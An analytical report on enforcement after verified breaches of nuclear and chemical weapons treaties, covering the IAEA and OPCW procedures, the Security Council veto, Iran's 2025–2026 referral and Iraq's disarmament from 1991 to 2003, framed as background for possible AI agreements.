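# Enforcement after verified violations of nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, and what it implies for AI agreements

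## The two inspection regimes and who can punish a violation

Two arms control agreements cover nearly every country and have permanent international inspectorates. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Since 1991, inspectors from these bodies or from special UN commissions have established that Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria broke their obligations. Other governments' responses ranged from war to almost nothing. This record now interests people who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied both bodies as possible models for one and concluded that enforcement is difficult and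 may have to come from outside such bodies.

Before either treaty existed, Fred Charles Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection will not stop a government from cheating unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, and then for a wider readership in *After Detection—What?* (1961), published in *Foreign Affairs*. Washington was then debating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate concerned how to detect secret tests. Iklé thought this neglected what would happen after detection, because a government planning to cheat will also consider whether it can discourage, dodge or absorb the reaction.

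Suppose a successful violation is worth G to the violator, inspectors catch it with probability p, and a violator that is caught loses the gain and suffers a further penalty C. Cheating then benefits the violator on average whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pC. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, any penalty larger than a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. At 50 per cent, the penalty has to exceed the whole gain. If C is zero, cheating is beneficial on average unless detection is certain, and if the violator also keeps its gain after detection, cheating is beneficial even then. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) also uses the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader. In practice nobody knows p or C with much precision, and C depends on decisions that other governments have yet to make.

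Of the four kinds of consequence Iklé considered, he had little faith in the first, world opinion, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". The second was the injured country's political reaction, including economic sanctions. He expected this to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured country would tire of it rather than put its other long-term policies at risk. The third was military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. These correspond to a C of zero, because the cheater gains if undetected and breaks even if caught.

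That left measures that go beyond restoration, such as a military build-up large enough to leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé thought these had the best chance of deterring violations, but the country that takes them has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and potential violators have to believe beforehand that it will. He also thought the public would need to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial, or the political will to punish would not last.

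All four categories assume that somebody responds. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a 2021 study by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, has a longer list that begins with inaction and accommodation, followed by renegotiation, diplomatic pressure, sanctions and military action. The study covers four cases, from the Versailles treaty to North Korea. One of its questions for each case was whether the violator and the enforcers had unequal stakes in the outcome.

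### Nuclear safeguards

Iklé was writing about two superpowers, either of which could punish the other's violations itself. The NPT, in force since 1970, is a different kind of bargain. It allows five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to keep nuclear weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire them and accepts IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the agency checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The treaty itself contains no penalties. A party may leave on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

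Each state has a separate agreement with the IAEA that sets out the details, following a standard text known as INFCIRC/153. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records against their own measurements, helped by devices such as seals and cameras. The stated objective is the timely detection of diversion "and deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection" (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). A decade earlier, Iklé had questioned the assumption that the risk of detection deters violations. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, the agency must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Where a state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access, the agency can draw a conclusion about the peaceful use of all the state's nuclear material.

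If inspectors find a breach, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets the procedure. They report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board decides that a violation has occurred (a non-compliance finding), it calls on the state to correct it immediately. The Board must also report the violation to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The report to the Security Council is called a referral. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on this procedure, notes that the Board can take the final steps one after another or all together, which gives it some choice over timing.

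The Board has two other routes to the Security Council, and neither requires proof of diversion. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board may make the same report if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board must weigh how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state a reasonable chance to supply more. Still, the clause shifts much of the burden onto the state. A state that blocks inspectors cannot defend itself by pointing out that they found nothing, and it cannot take a paragraph 19 finding to the arbitration that the agreement provides for other disputes. In urgent cases, paragraph 18 lets the Board demand an essential action from the state without waiting for any dispute to be settled.

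The remaining route is Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which requires the agency to notify the Security Council of any question arising from its work that falls within the Council's competence, even without a finding of non-compliance.

The agency's own penalties are modest. If a state does not correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance, but it can only call for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, can suspend a persistent violator from the privileges and rights of membership, but the Statute has no clause for expulsion. These penalties matter much more to a state that imports reactor fuel or relies on the agency's technical programmes than to one that has secretly built its own enrichment plant.

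### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the NPT because it allows no state to possess the weapons it covers. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, describe it as a ban on acquiring, possessing or using chemical weapons under any circumstances, and a duty to destroy existing stocks under inspection. It had 193 parties when they wrote. The OPCW, which runs the inspections, has a Technical Secretariat of inspectors and other staff, a 41-member Executive Council that supervises day to day, and a Conference of all the parties.

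Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and blocking one takes a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council. The rules are less clear about who decides whether a state has broken the treaty. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), Trapp, who worked on the negotiations as a technical adviser, recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to reach its own verdict while others expected the Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has that power, and he calls the decision a political one that should rest on the Secretariat's technical evidence.

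Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains most of the treaty's penalties. If a state does not correct a problem by the date the Executive Council sets, the Conference may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty until it complies, as it did with Syria in 2021. If a banned activity could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend "collective measures" to the parties. Each government decides whether to follow the recommendation, and Trapp notes that such measures cannot include force. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must take the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the case is also urgent, the Executive Council can refer it to them directly.

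The OPCW cannot expel a member, because under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention a party "shall not be deprived of its membership". The news site Syria Direct (2021) pointed to this rule when governments were considering how to penalise Damascus. The rule is useful because a government outside the organisation would have fewer obligations to its inspectors. But it also means the harshest penalty the OPCW can impose on a member is to take away rights, such as voting, that a government willing to gas people may not value highly.

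The IAEA and the OPCW can report violations to the Security Council and suspend rights, and the IAEA can also withhold help. Neither can impose general economic sanctions on a violator, or use or authorise force. Wasil and colleagues write that the two bodies can only report violations to the Security Council, which slightly understates their powers but is largely correct.

### The Security Council

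Those powers belong to the Security Council, which has fifteen members. Ten are elected for two-year terms, and the other five are permanent members, the same five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution through without supporting it.

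| Body | Members | Votes needed to act | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors (finding, referral) | 35 | Majority of those present and voting | No |
| IAEA General Conference (suspension) | All member states | Two-thirds of those present and voting, on the Board's recommendation | No |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Two-thirds of all members, or 28 | No |
| OPCW Conference | All parties | Consensus; failing that, after 24 hours, two-thirds of those present and voting | No |
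| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes, any of the five |

The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39 it must first decide that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A broken treaty does not automatically meet that test, so the Council makes its own political judgement even after the IAEA or the OPCW has found a violation. Article 41 then allows measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that these would be inadequate or have already failed, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces.

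Security Council decisions under Chapter VII can bind every UN member, but the Council has no customs service or army. Each government has to apply sanctions through its own law, as Wasil and colleagues note, and military action depends on states that volunteer for it. The IAEA Board must report any violation it finds to the Council, but the Council does not have to act on the report.

Trapp and Tang list several ways governments can respond to chemical weapons violations without the Security Council: the General Assembly can set up investigations, the Secretary-General has a standing mechanism for investigating alleged use, and individual states can impose their own sanctions or prosecute suspects in their own courts. None of these binds other countries as a Chapter VII decision does.

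Iklé hardly anticipated this role for the Council. Forty years later, Brad Roberts, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, asked in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) whether the Council's role had made Iklé's pessimism out of date. He found that much had improved. There were specialised treaty bodies, more experience with sanctions, and a Council whose permanent members had all joined the main nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. In 1992 those members had declared that they would treat the spread of such weapons as a threat to the peace, the wording that allows the Council to authorise force.

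He also found an obstacle that did not exist in the two-sided world Iklé wrote about. When a treaty has well over a hundred parties, a violation endangers only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's programme, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. Many governments distrusted American evidence, sometimes with reason, but Roberts added that others must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to penalties. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a government that asks for more proof really doubts the evidence.

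He argued that Russia and China defined their roles on the Security Council partly by distance from Washington or by a principle of non-interference, while the United States took only an intermittent interest in the Council. The alternative he considered most seriously was unilateral American military action, which he thought might remove a particular arsenal but would make the next coalition harder to build. He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime in the offending state. He concluded that the context had changed fundamentally since 1961 but the problem "hardly at all". That conclusion was provisional, because he was generalising mainly from Iraq and North Korea, and both cases were unresolved when he wrote. On his account, the thing to watch is whether the five permanent members care enough about a given violation to act on it together.

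Punishing a violation through these institutions takes several steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

1. Inspectors gather evidence, and the IAEA Board or the OPCW's political bodies turn it into a formal verdict.
2. The agency refers the case to the Security Council.
3. The Council takes the case up, finds a threat to the peace, and adopts a resolution with nine votes and no veto.
4. Governments apply the sanctions in their own ports, banks and companies, while independent monitors report on who is evading them.
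5. If sanctions fail, the Council authorises force, or some states use it without the Council's permission.

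## How an inspector's finding becomes a formal verdict

Inside the IAEA, the agency's own staff establish the facts, and the governments on the Board decide what to call them.

Inspectors audit what a state has declared and wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for uranium or plutonium particles too small to see. When the results do not match the declaration, the agency asks the state to explain and may ask to visit other places. This exchange can last years. The Director General reports on it to the Board's quarterly meetings, but even a damning report leads to no verdict unless some government drafts a resolution and wins a majority. Abstentions do not count, so a minority of the Board can pass a resolution if enough other members abstain. The Board can use a resolution to ask for more cooperation, commission another report or record a finding of non-compliance. Sending that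 finding to the Security Council can take another resolution, because the Statute obliges the Board to report it but sets no deadline.

### What a finding establishes

"Non-compliance" has no agreed definition. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that the term does not appear in the NPT or the safeguards agreements, and that neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to define it. She presumes they wanted room to handle unusual cases. The agency's glossary, which has no legal force, describes it as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement. That covers both a laboratory that failed to report a few grams of uranium and a government hiding an enrichment plant.

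The agency can make a finding without showing what a state wanted the material for, because safeguards are also meant to detect diversion "for purposes unknown". A finding is therefore not proof of a weapons programme. Alvira worries that governments will read more into a finding than it contains, and cites reports that Israel timed its 2025 attack on Iran to follow one.

The lack of a definition also lets an accused state propose its own. In an earlier dispute, Iran argued that the Board could not act because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* rejects this argument on the grounds that it does not matter whether the staff use the word. It cites Libya, which had admitted to an undeclared weapons programme. By September 2026 Iran had a different test. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on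 Iran Safeguards Agreement* that a finding needs credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram". Requiring such evidence is reasonable, but the point about diversion would make it the only breach that counts, although Article XII.C refers to any non-compliance and paragraph 19 of the standard agreement lets the Board act when inspectors cannot tell whether material has been diverted.

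### Iran, from uranium traces to the Security Council

Iran's present case began in 2019, when the IAEA asked about possible nuclear work that Iran had not declared. Inspectors then visited three undeclared sites, Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020. At each they found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning people had processed the uranium (IAEA, 2025). A fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had undergone extensive "sanitization", the agency's term for cleaning or demolition that removes evidence.

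After five years of questions, the Board asked in November 2024 for a full assessment. Director General Rafael Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Grossi told the Board that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it. The inspectors could not determine whether the material from the three sites still existed outside safeguards. Separately, some of the uranium from metal-making experiments at a Tehran laboratory in 1995–2000 was missing from the accounts.

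Iran replied within days in the Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran (2025), which attributed the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage and said Iran's security services had recently found new clues to it. Iran said Varamin had been a sodium sulphate extraction site that closed in 2004 because it was unprofitable. It dismissed much of the remaining evidence as Israeli forgeries and objected that the agency had linked two of the sites with the help of a single poor satellite image. It also noted that the Board had closed its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015.

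Some of these objections have merit, since outsiders cannot check intelligence that a hostile state supplied, and the Board had closed the earlier file. But the agency's own inspectors collected the particles more than three years after that closure, and Iran did not deny that the particles were there. It blamed sabotage, and was still promising supporting documents six years after the first samples were taken.

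On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board adopted a resolution drafted by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 members voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The remaining two did not vote (DW). The Board made a finding under each of the three available routes to the Security Council. It found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. It also found, in the language of paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place, and that Grossi's inability to vouch for the programme raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4.

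The Board made all three findings but put off reporting them to the UN Security Council, promising to address the report's "timing and content" later. The four sponsors explained the delay when they finally proposed the referral. In their statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said members had wanted to give Iran time to change course. Iran had immediately responded to the Board's findings by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the findings, and the United States soon joined the attacks.

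The Board put the report off again in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. On 10 June 2026 it adopted another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, but again made no referral. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), contains the words "recalls" and "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance", so the Board was repeating an existing verdict. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing. The Board's documents show that the finding came a year earlier, the day before the first strikes. The date matters because Iran's main defence is that the attacks caused the violations, and they cannot have caused violations that the Board had already condemned.

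The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. It passed Resolution GOV/2026/61 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against it (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, along with those of June 2025 and June 2026, to the Security Council and the General Assembly. By then its complaints covered the bombed plants and a missing stockpile as well as the traces. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

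IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral imposed no new sanctions and that Russia and China could veto any further measures.

### Iran's objection and the Western reply

Najafi told the Board that the joint US-Israeli attacks of 2025 and 2026 had made safe access to the facilities "materially impossible". He said that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons, and that the Board could not blame Iran for the resulting loss of continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where nuclear material is. He cited Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on obligations that events have made impossible to perform, and Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. But he insisted that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations and was merely unable to carry them out.

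The four Western states answered in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said the agency had repeatedly stated that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out and that it could return at short notice. They also maintained that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They added that Iran had given the agency no information about its declared facilities and material since June, and that the agency still did not know the exact location of Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

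The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. An assurance about technical and nuclear safety covers the condition of the plants, but not the risk that inspectors could be killed in an air raid. That risk was real, because a second war had begun on 28 February 2026 and, according to Najafi, the United States resumed its attacks three weeks after the two sides signed a memorandum in June.

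Iran's case for withholding information is weaker than its case for refusing access. In June the Board had asked for complete inventories as well as visits, and Iran could have sent a list of its uranium without admitting anybody. A list of locations would help anyone planning the next strike, which gives Iran an obvious motive for silence but does not make reporting impossible. Iranian officials weakened the argument further after the vote when, according to the Arms Control Association, they said that Tehran was willing to resume inspections, but only as part of a broader diplomatic agreement. That could mean that a deal would make inspections safe by ending the attacks, or equally that Iran was holding back inspections as a bargaining chip. The public record does not settle which.

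At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). When the Board met in November, the only inspections he could report from the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The four Western states accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

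### How long the Board takes

Iran's earlier case moved faster after the verdict. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in a resolution on 24 September 2005 and referred it less than five months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) also takes that resolution as a starting point. The table compares both Iranian cases with the others. Its dates for Iraq, both North Korean cases and Iran's first referral come from the list of referrals kept by Security Council Report, a research organisation in New York.

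| Case | Breach came to light | Board's verdict | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | First binding Council measure that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Mid-1991, in inspections after the Gulf War | 18 July 1991 | Large majority | Resolution 707, August 1991 |
| Romania | 1992, by its own disclosure | June 1992 | No formal vote | None |
| North Korea | 1992 | 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | None |
| North Korea | December 2002, when it expelled inspectors | 12 February 2003 | 31–0–2 | Resolution 1718, October 2006 |
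| Libya | December 2003, by its own disclosure | 10 March 2004 | Consensus | None |
| Iran | August 2002 | 24 September 2005; referral 4 February 2006 | 22–1–12; referral 27–3–5 | Resolution 1696, July 2006 |
| Syria | April 2008 | 9 June 2011 | 17–6–11 | None |
| Iran | 2019 | 12 June 2025; referral 9 September 2026 | 19–3–11; referral 23–3–8 | None by November 2026 |

The Board reached a verdict quickly when the accused state had confessed, had just lost a war or had openly thrown the inspectors out. It took less than three months for Libya and less than two for North Korea in 2003. When a state denied the charge and kept talking, the Board usually took years: about three for Iran's first case, three for Syria and six for Iran's second. The exception was North Korea in 1993, which disputed the evidence and still received a verdict within a year.

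Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of proving a violation. Syria's suspected reactor at Dair Alzour was already rubble when the agency first heard of it. Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes how Yukiya Amano, then Director General, tried to corroborate American intelligence, mainly aerial photographs, with public evidence before he agreed that the building had been a reactor. The long wait between the finding against Iran and the country's second referral is harder to explain by a lack of evidence, because the Board had already accepted the facts and used the delay to leave room for diplomacy.

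Binding Security Council measures followed in just three of the eight cases, and for North Korea they came only after it had tested a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls the Statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that states would correct violations quickly. It also says that every case has been politically controversial, and considers this inevitable.

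### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea and Egypt both broke their safeguards agreements without receiving a formal verdict. In 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. Egypt had failed to report small experiments with uranium and thorium, and its case came before the Board in early 2005. The Board expressed concern in the chair's summary, but it passed no resolution, made no finding of non-compliance and referred neither case to the UN Security Council.

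*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the South Korean and Egyptian cases as "effectively cases of non-compliance" and says the Board's response added to the confusion about what the term means. It is easy to accuse the Board of selective treatment, because South Korea and Egypt were American partners and Iran, which the Board was investigating in the same months, was not. Iran still accuses the agency of double standards.

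The usual reply is that the quantities were tiny, the work had stopped, and both states had answered the agency's questions and corrected their declarations. A finding is meant to make a state correct its behaviour, so there was little left to correct.

That reply explains the Security Council's lack of interest better than it explains the Board's silence. Romania had also disclosed its own breach, the separation of about a tenth of a gram of plutonium under its former dictator, and the Board still reported it to the Council for information. It did the same with Libya, which was cooperating fully by then. The Board could have treated South Korea and Egypt the same way with little harm to either. Because it did not, a finding of non-compliance came to look more like a penalty for states the Board distrusted than a statement that a state had broken the rules.

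The South Korean precedent does not help Iran much on the facts. South Korea's undeclared work was smaller than what the agency describes in Iran, and South Korea explained it within months. The Board waited six years for a credible explanation from Iran before it voted.

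## Iraq: disarmament ordered by the Security Council and backed by force

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council has never backed a disarmament demand with stronger means. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country, and an embargo blocked Iraq's oil exports until they had finished. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to complete its disarmament, though Iraq had largely disarmed twelve years earlier.

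### What the IAEA missed before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA safeguards, and Israel had bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq still built a secret nuclear weapons programme during the 1980s, and the agency did not notice. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes that this happened because governments had designed safeguards to verify declared material and installations, since everyone assumed that a state that joined the treaty would keep its word. Iraq hid most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre.

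After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched uranium that was under IAEA safeguards. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* puts the aim at one or two weapons, which Iraq could not have finished before 1991. Without the war, Iraq's own enrichment plants would probably have given it a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

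These discoveries led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen verification, and knows of no major violation that the strengthened system has missed.

### The ceasefire terms

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms for ending the war over Kuwait. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. The nuclear terms were stricter than the NPT's, because Iraq also had to give up any material usable in a weapon, which other parties to the treaty may hold under safeguards. Iraq had 15 days to declare its holdings. The Council then allowed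 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to carry it out.

The UN had banned trade with Iraq in August 1990 to get it out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 let food in and allowed other essential civilian supplies with a UN committee's approval, but kept the ban on Iraqi exports, above all oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Because this penalty was already in force, the Council did not have to vote for new ones each time Iraq cheated. But any permanent member could keep the embargo going indefinitely by vetoing a decision to end it.

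The Council gave the chemical, biological and missile work to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and the nuclear work to an IAEA Action Team, which started with three professional staff. Both teams had far wider powers than ordinary IAEA inspectors. They could choose sites Iraq had not declared, arrive without notice, demand any document or interview, and take weapons away and destroy them. They also had photographs from American U-2 aircraft. Baute asks whether a verification body could "dream of better conditions". Even so, the work the Council had scheduled in days took years.

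### Concealment and partial admission

Iraq's first nuclear declaration omitted the uranium enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, two centrifuge sites and the weapons development centre at Al Atheer, according to an IAEA report reproduced by FAS. Inspections started in May 1991, and over the summer surprise visits and swipe samples forced Iraq to admit part of the programme. In August the Security Council adopted Resolution 707, which condemned a "serious violation" of its earlier demands and ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity until it was in full compliance. *A Decade of Deception and Defiance*, a White House fact sheet republished by Scoop, summarises the terms.

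That same summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, and documents about them, without inspectors present. It admitted this to UNSCOM in March 1992. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), an American research centre, compares what Iraq had declared with what it had kept back.

| Item | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
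| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special warheads (for chemical or biological agents) | 30 | 45 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

The secret destruction was itself a violation, and it left Iraq unable to prove that it had disarmed. Inspectors spent years digging up fragments in the desert to try to work out how many weapons Iraq had destroyed.

It is easier to count what the inspectors destroyed themselves. UNSCOM (1998) listed 48 long-range missiles and 30 chemical warheads as destroyed, the same numbers that Iraq had declared. It also listed 38,537 chemical munitions, some of them empty, 690 tonnes of chemical agent, more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it, and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. By early 1994 the IAEA's team had removed all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the country. It had also demolished Al Atheer,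 although Iraq still denied that the site had anything to do with weapons.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of all the weapons programmes, fled Iraq. To pre-empt what he might reveal, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents, described the crash programme, and let inspectors meet the scientists, where before it had usually offered a spokesperson. It also admitted for the first time that it had produced VX, a nerve agent, and by June 1996 it had raised its declared amount from 240 kilograms to 3.9 tonnes.

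Kamel also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, a statement that became public only in 2003. At the time, Iraq's admissions mainly convinced inspectors that it had been lying for four years, and UNSCOM responded with more intrusive inspections. The mistrust was reasonable, but because of it Iraq gained little by confessing. The new information did settle most questions about the nuclear programme, and by 1997 the IAEA had what Baute calls a "coherent picture" of it, consistent across all credible sources.

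### The permanent members divide

The Council backed UNSCOM in its confrontations with Baghdad for several years before its unity broke down. Roberts gives two main reasons. Some permanent members began to put resuming the oil trade ahead of disarmament. Some had also concluded that Washington would keep the sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, as American leaders had hinted. This weakened the bargain in Resolution 687, because Iraq had less reason to disarm if the embargo would stay anyway.

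Iraq worked to widen the split. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, described this effort in *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 findings. Saddam aimed his diplomacy at Russia, France and China, personally approved a list of foreigners who received vouchers for Iraqi oil, and made trade deals with neighbouring governments outside UN control. The Group estimated that Iraq earned more than $11 billion in illicit income between the early 1990s and 2003.

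In a confrontation in early 1998, Iraq avoided military action by dividing the Council. Later that year it ended all cooperation with the inspectors and lost even its supporters on the Council. The inspectors withdrew on 16 December because an attack was coming, and American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. President George W. Bush later said that Iraq had "kicked out the inspectors", but Iraq had stopped cooperating with them, not expelled them. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) concluded that the bombing had ended UNSCOM.

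Inspectors stayed out for almost four years. In December 1999 the Council tried to bring them back with Resolution 1284. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and offered to suspend economic sanctions if inspectors reported cooperation in key areas, instead of waiting for complete disarmament. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq refused. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation that reported in 2016, quotes a November 2000 intelligence assessment that Saddam felt "little pressure to negotiate" because smuggling had grown so much.

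Without inspectors, governments had to judge Iraq's weapons from satellite pictures, purchase records and defectors. Baute writes that pictures could not show whether nuclear work was going on, and that defectors could invent stories nobody could check.

### The civilian cost

Ordinary Iraqis bore much of the burden of this enforcement. Resolution 687 exempted food from the sanctions, but Iraq depended on oil exports and could buy little food while they were embargoed. The Council could approve limited oil sales to pay for supplies, and from late 1996 it did so on a large scale through the Oil-for-Food programme, which Saddam had been reluctant to accept. The Survey Group thought the programme rescued the economy from a "terminal decline created by sanctions".

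The best-known estimate of the harm done by sanctions was wrong. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey carried out with the Iraqi government, which appeared to show that the death rate of children under five in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled, from 56 to 131 per 1,000 live births. UNICEF estimated that about half a million fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, and critics of sanctions repeated that number for years. Several surveys taken after Saddam's government fell found no rise on that scale. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared the surveys in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 and concluded that his government had manipulated the 1999 data.

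That correction removes the estimate of half a million deaths, but it does not mean that sanctions did little harm, since a collapsing economy hurts people in ways that a survey of child deaths does not record. Iraq's government also shared responsibility for the harm. British intelligence judged in 2001 that Iraq was slow to follow UN advice on distributing food, and that Saddam needed his people to suffer in order to campaign against the sanctions. The campaign worked, and by then, according to the same assessment, most countries thought the economic sanctions were ineffective and should end.

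### The last inspections

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government decided on regime change in Iraq. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded it to go through the UN first. Iraq agreed on 16 September 2002 to let inspectors return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*.

On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, whose text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a "final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare all its programmes. Inspectors could enter presidential palaces, freeze all movement around a site and interview people abroad. False statements together with a failure to cooperate would count as a further breach, which the Council would meet to consider.

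The members did not agree on what would happen after that. France welcomed a two-stage process in which no breach would lead automatically to war. The American representative said that nothing in the text stopped any country from enforcing UN resolutions itself. The unanimous vote did not resolve this disagreement, and four months later the United States and its allies invaded Iraq without a new resolution authorizing force.

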